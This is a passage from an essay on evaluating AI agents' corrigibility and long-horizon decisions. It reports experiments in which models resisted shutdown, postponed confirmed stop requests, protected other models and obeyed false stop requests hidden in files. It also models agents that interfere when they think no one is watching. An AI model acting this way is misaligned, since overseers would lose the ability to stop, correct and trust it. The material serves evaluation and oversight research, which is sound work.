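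The algorithms divided in the same way in a small grid world where a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, whereas Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In a second grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its movements were random afterward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and did badly, while the other two avoided it. An agent that ignores modifications to its actions accepts interruption but also overlooks damage to itself.

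The Q-learning agent left its off switch alone because its training ignored interruptions, which is different from being willing to stop. Language models may not be indifferent to interruptions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that an agent will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about how people may override its decisions. Group relative policy optimisation, the training method in the experiments on exploration hacking, will discourage whatever led to a block if the block lowers the reward. It therefore probably behaves more like evolution strategies than like Q-learning.

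### Definitions of corrigibility

Not resisting is only part of corrigibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015. A corrigible system:

1. tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
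4. preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

A system with no way to repair its shutdown button can't show that it meets the third condition. Elliott Thornley's narrower definition requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent the button from being pressed or to get it pressed, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Without the competence requirement, a system that never did anything would pass. Thorstad drops the ban on trying to get the button pressed, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to turn it off.

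Thornley also proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that can influence whether someone presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed. Suppose the agent values staying on at 1 and shutting down at 0, and the chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing and 10% if it interferes. Interfering then has an expected value of 0.9, and doing nothing 0.5. An agent with the same preferences but no means of interfering would do nothing and might look corrigible. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. A designer might try to make that assumption false.

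In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define "shutdown instructability", a variant of corrigibility that concerns only an agent's behaviour. The agent must follow the person's instructions fully and must not inappropriately influence the decision to disengage it. They prove that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. Without the second requirement, an agent could avoid ever disobeying a request to stop by persuading its user never to make one.

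### Three reasons for not resisting

Suppose the developer tells the coding agent to stop in the middle of a run, and it stops. If it had no way to continue, its compliance isn't evidence that it was willing, since an unwilling agent would have stopped too. It may still have been willing, just as Jones acted for his own reasons although Black left him no alternative, and its inability to resist doesn't count against it.

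Alternatively, the agent may have had a way to interfere but expected a monitor to block it. Suppose it values finishing the task at 1, stopping at 0 and a blocked attempt at −0.5, because it thinks a blocked attempt would lead to retraining. If q is its estimate of the chance of a block, interfering is worth

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 0.5 = 1 − 1.5q.

This is above 0 when q is less than two-thirds. An agent that thinks a block is 90% likely will therefore stop, but it will interfere if it comes to think nobody is watching. Its compliance shows that monitoring deters it, which is useful to know but gives little reassurance about a deployment with weaker monitoring.

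Finally, the agent may have believed that it could interfere successfully and stopped anyway. Only this kind of compliance is good evidence that it is willing to stop. Even so, it might have stopped because it had little left to do, or because it thought the request was a test.

### Experiments with shutdown

The best-known shutdown experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thorstad reports that they gave 13 leading models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in about nine out of ten runs.

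The instructions were arguably ambiguous, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 almost stopped resisting, but Grok 4 still resisted in about seven runs out of ten. Its rate fell to around 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally outranks the user's messages, instead of the user's message.

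A Google DeepMind team then clarified the instructions further by explaining how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models after this change. It did not return when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. These results fit a drive to complete the task better than a drive to survive. As in the replays with Mythos 5, the models could have stopped at any point.

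Ambiguity is at most a partial excuse. A developer can't foresee every situation in which someone will need to stop an agent, and an agent should obey a request to stop even if an earlier message didn't give that request the right priority. Thorstad is right, though, that one task in which nothing harmful could happen is weak evidence about catastrophes. Resistance also seems less common in ordinary work. *The Law of Stop* reports that it was among the least frequent misaligned motives, at roughly 16%, in a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios.

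Models may also resist to protect other models. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew those models existed. A system that accepted its own shutdown but obstructed another model's would pass a test that covered only its own.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested shutdown in more ordinary settings by inserting requests to stop into recorded agent sessions. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks and on 50 recorded sessions with real developers. They inserted six kinds of request at ten points in each task or session, which gave 63,000 tests in all. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature.

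Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on the developer sessions. The signature check matters because without it, an agent could reasonably ignore a message that might be forged. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the check, and another set in which they hid false stop requests in files and query results. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

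| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

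Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could check, so it was probably wary of forgery rather than unwilling to stop. An evaluator who saw only the middle column would have ranked it among the least corrigible models. Gemini's low non-compliance rates are less impressive than they look, because it also stopped for most of the false requests.

Qwen's failures to stop are harder to excuse. On Terminal-Bench 2, models' most common reason for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious. Most of the responses that gave this reason came from Qwen, and few of them used the check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. Models that did check did not always comply. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Kimi, for example, confirmed one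 request and then postponed stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

Some failures probably came from confusion about the interface. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models issued another task command without refusing or postponing. A monitor that checked only for explicit refusals would have missed most of the resistance.

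These experiments measure how a model responds to a request it has already received. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not test whether an agent would try to prevent the request. Their software also blocked the commands that models proposed, and a reply agreeing to stop did not show that the agent would have stayed off.

### A test of willingness

To test whether the coding agent is willing to stop, the developer has to make it possible for the agent to continue. The test should run on an isolated copy, where the off switch is replaced by a harmless stand-in that the agent can disable. The agent needs a reason to continue, such as a nearly finished repair, and a way to confirm that the request to stop is genuine. As Biyani and colleagues recommend, it should also be able to influence whether the request is made, so that the test shows whether it tries to prevent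 the request as well as whether it complies.

The developer should first check that the agent is able to interfere, by permitting and asking it to disable the switch in some runs. If it fails, its good behaviour in the other runs is weak evidence. The developer should then vary what the agent believes about monitoring, giving it good reason to expect a block in some runs and to think that interference would work in others. The agent's reasoning may help to show whether it believed this, though it may not mention the monitoring.

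The agent must also treat the situation as real. Biyani and colleagues used two other models to rate how likely various transcripts were to come from a test. Even with the inserted stop request, the developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. The two benchmarks scored 0.95 and 0.98. Recorded work is therefore a better starting point than a benchmark task, although the agent under test might detect signs of a test that the judging models missed.

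Suppose the agent disables the switch in 285 of 300 runs when asked to. When it gets a genuine request to stop, it interferes in none of the 300 runs where it expects to be blocked, but in 45 of the 300 where it expects to succeed. Its compliance when it expects a block is then at least partly due to the monitor. If it instead never interferes in either set, the developer can be 95% confident that it would interfere in fewer than 1% of similar runs where it expected to succeed. Inability would not explain that result, since the agent has shown that it can disable the switch.

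## Several steps ahead: regret and the system's own later choices

The shutdown tests concern a single decision, whether to stop or carry on, but most of a coding agent's work takes many decisions. To repair a program, it has to find the fault, change the code and check the result, and it can give up at any point. Suppose it would give up halfway, even though nothing would prevent it from finishing. Philosophers disagree about whether a finished repair should then count among its options at the start.

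### Regret against a chosen class

The disagreement matters for regret, because regret compares what a system achieved with the best of some set of alternatives. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call this set the competitor class. In terms of value,

regret = highest value of any member of the class − value of what the system did.

The formula works with any competitor class, and the evaluator has to choose one. A competitor class is therefore an option set whose members may be whole courses of action.

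Suppose half of an agent's tasks involve easy faults, which it can repair 80% of the time, and half involve hard ones, which it can never repair. As before, a repair is worth 1, an honest report 0.4 and anything else 0. Always attempting a repair is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per task, the same as always reporting. Attempting to repair easy faults and reporting hard ones is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. An agent that always reports therefore has no regret against the class of policies that make the same move every time, but has a regret of 0.2 per task against a class that includes the policy of choosing by fault type.

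Adding policies to the class an agent is compared against can't lower its regret, and these classes grow quickly. With two moves and ten kinds of situation, there are 1,024 policies, only two of which use the same move in every situation. A large class is a fair standard only if the agent can tell the situations apart. If it can't distinguish easy faults from hard ones before it starts, a policy that treats them differently isn't one of its options.

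### When a different action would have changed the response

In many benchmarks, each task starts afresh, so an agent's action on one task doesn't affect the next. In real work, people and programs respond to what an agent does. Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 tasks in a row but will ignore all its later output if it edits the tests on the first task. If the agent edits them, its later work is worth nothing, and its total for the 100 tasks is 0.

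There are two ways to calculate its regret. Let v be the value of a task, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the agent's actions, and y₁, y₂ and so on a sequence from the competitor class. For whichever sequence in the class gives the highest figure,

external regret = the sum, over all tasks t, of v(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ) − v(x₁, …, xₜ);

policy regret = the sum, over all tasks t, of v(y₁, …, yₜ) − v(x₁, …, xₜ).

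Calculating external regret means changing one action at a time while keeping the agent's actual history. An honest report would have been worth 0.4 on the first task and nothing on the other 99, so the agent's external regret against always reporting is 0.4. Calculating policy regret means changing the whole sequence of actions and letting the developer respond to it. An agent that always reported would have earned 100 × 0.4 = 40, so the policy regret is 40. (Arora and colleagues use losses instead of values, and average over the agent's random choices.)

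Arora and colleagues object that external regret describes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to one sequence of actions while the agent secretly plays another. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for it when the environment adapts to the agent. An algorithm that found an action with ruinous consequences and kept repeating it would also have low external regret, because nothing else it could do from there would turn out better. Arora and colleagues say such an algorithm is only learning "how to make its competitors look bad". Grading a long run by checking whether each step was the best one available at that point risks the same mistake, since an agent that deleted the only backup at step 3 and then behaved perfectly would lose marks for just one step.

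Policy regret is the better measure here, but no learning algorithm can guarantee to keep it low in every environment. For any algorithm, there is an environment that punishes one of its possible first moves forever and punishes nothing else. Arora and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for environments with a limited memory. If the developer ignored the agent for only ten tasks after each edit, the agent could learn the effect of a move by repeating it for much longer than ten tasks and averaging the results. This makes learning slower. Over a million rounds, an algorithm with an external regret of about 1,000 (the square root of a million) would, once modified in this way, have a policy regret of about 10,000, ignoring constants, which is still only 0.01 per round.

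Policy regret accounts for how the environment would have responded to a different first move. But the agent would also have responded, through its own later choices. Evaluators can either predict those choices, as they would predict the developer's choices, or treat them as still open.

### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, quoted in Portmore's *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (2016). A journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Nobody is better qualified and he isn't too busy, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome because nobody would review the book. If he declined, someone else would write a review, but it wouldn't be as good.

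Actualists think the professor should decline, because declining would turn out better than accepting. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) points out that the two sides may agree completely about what he can do. They disagree about which of those actions are relevant options, so an account of ability does not settle the matter by itself.

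Actualism seems to let people escape obligations by having bad characters. *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (Timmerman and Swenson 2019) adapts a case about a woman who likes torturing animals and has caught a stray cat. If she let it go, she would later catch it again and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortured it for five minutes now, she would leave it alone afterwards. Actualism implies that she ought to torture the cat for five minutes, although she could easily not torture it at all. If she does so to avoid doing something worse, it is also hard to explain why she is to blame.

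Possibilism has the opposite problem, because following it can lead to disaster. In a case from Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism*, two injections would cure a patient, but the first alone would kill him. If his doctor, Stella, gave the first, she would then freely decide not to give the second. If she gives neither, he stays ill but lives. Possibilism implies that she should give the first injection. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation to give neither if she isn't going to give both.

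That reply is less satisfying for someone advising her. A friend who knew what Stella would do should surely tell her to leave the syringe alone. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this but denies that good advice must be true. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on the child turning right, we should not say "Turn right". Feldman's point defends possibilism as a theory of obligation, but an adviser then needs something other than possibilism to decide what to say.

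Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists of an unusual kind, held that the professor ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write the review. He can't do both, but they reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write it, so he would have had no obligation to decline. In their view, the two obligations come from different sets of options, and which set is right "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to", a remark quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009). This is close to what an evaluator of AI systems needs, though it leaves the professor without a clear answer about what to do next.

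### What the agent can secure now

Portmore thinks the story leaves out an important detail, which is whether the professor could do anything now to make sure he writes the review. If a firm resolution made when he accepts would lead him to write it, he should accept and make that resolution. If no present resolution would affect what he does when the book arrives, he has no more control over his later conduct than Portmore has over the next US Congress. Writing the review is then not yet one of his options, and he should decline.

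An agent can also secure a later action in ways other than making a resolution. Portmore imagines that the professor has agreed with a colleague that whenever he copies the colleague into an email accepting a task, he bets $10,000 that he will do it. Accepting the review in such an email would make him write it, so he should send one. A coding agent might do something similar by writing a plan that it will reread at every step, or by asking the scaffold to reject a half-finished repair.

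Portmore's *What Are Our Options?* calls a course of action "scrupulously securable" if, roughly, intentions the agent could form now, together with attitudes it may reasonably hold, would lead it to carry out the whole course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the part about attitudes with Doug, who will eat a healthy dinner instead of pizza only if he convinces himself that his life depends on it. He has no good reason to believe that, so the healthy dinner isn't an option for him. The view fits the decision-theoretic account well, because it limits options to what a present decision can settle.

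An agent can also make several choices at the same moment. In an example from Holly Goldman, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes without accelerating, which will hold up the traffic. She would do better to accelerate, given that she will change lanes, and better to stay in her lane, given that she won't accelerate. But if she did both, she would hit the truck. Goldman concluded that we should compare complete combinations of actions rather than hold fixed anything the agent is freely doing at the time. The same applies to an agent that sends two commands in one message. An evaluator who assessed each command on the assumption that the other would stay the same could recommend a new pair that does more damage than the original.

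The main objection to Portmore's view is that it still excuses people for faults they could easily correct later. Timmerman and Swenson describe Gabi, who has $500 that she could use tomorrow to save three lives. Nothing she intends today would make her do so, although tomorrow she would only have to decide to. Knowing this, she spends the money on a tablet today so that she never has to face the choice. Saving the three lives isn't securable today, so buying the tablet seems permissible on Portmore's view. Yet she seems just as blameworthy as she would be if she bought it tomorrow. Timmerman and Swenson believe actualists can solve this problem, but it is serious for evaluators, because an agent that always abandoned long repairs could avoid criticism by never starting one.

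### Two values for the same action

Most of this literature assumes a definite fact about what the agent would do later, but for an agent that samples its actions, there may be only probabilities. Cohen and Timmerman argue that the same holds for free choices in general, and that an agent should therefore take the next action with the highest expected value, given how likely each later choice is. One can accept their rule for AI agents without accepting their view of free will.

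Their rule closely resembles a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. If π is the agent's present policy, the present-policy value of taking action a in situation s is

Q^π(s, a) = expected total reward from taking a in s and then following π.

The best-policy value is

Q*(s, a) = expected total reward from taking a in s and then following the best policy.

In the experiments on modified actions, Sarsa estimated present-policy value, which assumes that the agent will later choose as it would under its current policy. This corresponds to actualism. Q-learning estimated best-policy value, which corresponds to possibilism because it assumes that the agent will later make the best choices it could. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly classifies Sarsa as on-policy and Q-learning as off-policy.

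In a new task with different numbers, the coding agent can ask the developer for help, which is worth 0.6, or start a repair, which is worth 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. It has the skill to finish, but would do so only 10% of the time. Otherwise it would lose track of the plan and give up. Writing the plan down first would raise its chance of finishing to 70%.

| What the agent does after starting | Value of asking | Value of starting | Better first step |
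|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its present policy (actualism) | 0.6 | 0.1 | Ask |
| Takes the best later steps (possibilism) | 0.6 | 1 | Start the repair |
| Follows a plan it writes down now (Portmore's view) | 0.6 | 0.7 | Write the plan and start |

Suppose the agent starts a repair without a plan and gives up. Starting was a mistake that lost 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by present-policy value, but it was right by best-policy value, under which the only mistake was giving up. Both measures assign the same values to the last step, 1 for finishing and 0 for giving up, because no choices come after it.

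The ranking also depends on the stakes. Starting has the higher present-policy value only if the chance of finishing is greater than

(value of asking − value of an unfinished repair) ÷ (value of a finished repair − value of an unfinished repair).

Here the agent should start the repair only if its chance of finishing is above 60%. If an unfinished repair would corrupt the developer's data and was worth −9, that threshold would rise to 96%. If instead asking were worth only 0.05, the threshold would fall to 5%, and the agent should start even with a 10% chance of finishing. Cohen and Timmerman use such differences to explain why people's intuitions conflict. Actualism is more tempting when the best outcome is only slightly better than the safe one and the worst is terrible, while possibilism is more tempting when the safe outcome is nearly as bad as the worst.

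The evaluator must define a separate option set for "the best policy". As on the modal account, this set should include only policies that the agent has the skill to carry out. If the agent could finish only a quarter of its repairs however persistent it was, starting would have a best-policy value of 0.25, and asking would be better on both measures. The evaluator also has to make the same assumption about later steps for every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does this in its definition of instrumental value, which compares two actions followed by the same continuation rule. According to the paper, such a comparison can show that one action is better than another, but not that it is the best of all.

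Nobody seems to have published this match between the philosophical views and the two action values, so it is an explanation of the dispute, not an established result. The fit is imperfect because reward may not reflect what is morally valuable, and possibilists usually consider the rest of an agent's life instead of a single task. The closest recent work derives obligations from values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give one algorithm for checking whether an agent has the right "strategic obligations" and another for changing its policy to meet them. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study how an agent can learn to carry out its mission as well as possible while satisfying such a constraint.

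### Which value an overseer needs

An overseer who has to decide what the agent should do next, and can't change the agent first, needs to know each option's present-policy value. The overseer is in the same position as Stella's friend. It makes no sense to approve a repair because it would be excellent if finished when the agent will probably abandon it. Giving an agent access to a live database may likewise be the first step of the best possible plan, but the overseer has to consider what this agent would do with the access.

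Agents can make the same mistake about themselves. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models people who are only partly aware of their lack of self-control. Such a person may pass up a good option because they plan to complete a better one, but then never complete it. Offering more options can therefore turn someone who would have finished a task into a procrastinator. Similarly, a coding agent that could rewrite a whole module might plan to do so, never finish, and never make the small repair it would otherwise have completed.

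A developer deciding what to improve also needs best-policy value. In the example, the agent loses 0.4 by asking for help instead of completing the repair. Present-policy value leaves out this loss and may not reflect progress either. If training raised the chance of finishing from 10% to 50%, asking would still be the better first step, so an agent that chose well would earn 0.6 both before and after. A developer who looked only at total reward might conclude that the training had achieved nothing. If the chance rose to 80%, starting the repair would be worth 0.8, and the agent's total reward would increase.

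Best-policy value is also the safer measure when evaluators test for dangerous skills. A model that always gave up halfway through designing an attack would have a low present-policy value for starting one, but a criminal could restart it from the halfway point or tell it to keep going. If it has the skill to finish, evaluators should count that skill, whether the model gives up out of carelessness, good values or a wish to hide what it can do.

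Assigning blame requires applying both measures to what the agent had reason to believe at each step. An agent that knew its record and started without a plan was reckless to start, and at fault again when it gave up. If it had good reason to expect to finish, it was at fault only for giving up. An agent that asks for help because it knows it would give up has made a sensible choice, but the developer can still criticise its tendency to give up.

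Michael McKinsey's theory of levels of obligation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for this kind of mixed verdict. An agent has a primary obligation to take the best course open to it, and a further obligation for each other course that is better than the one it actually takes. Leaving aside the option of writing a plan, an agent that starts a repair and gives up has failed in two obligations, to finish the repair and to ask for help, while an agent that asks for help has failed only in the first. By buying the tablet today, Gabi would therefore still have failed to do the best she could.

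To estimate present-policy value, the developer can make the agent start a repair in randomly chosen runs without intervening afterward, or use off-policy evaluation if the records contain enough repairs. Best-policy value is harder to measure because nobody can observe the best policy directly. A practical method is to save 100 repairs at the halfway point and resume each one twice, once as usual and once with an instruction to continue until the work is done. If the agent finishes 10 as usual and 85 with the instruction, it had the skill to finish most of them. A repair with the instruction is then worth about 0.85, more than asking for help, so the developer should add the instruction and let the agent start. If the agent finishes only 12 with the instruction, and more time and better tools don't help, it probably lacks the skill and should ask for help.
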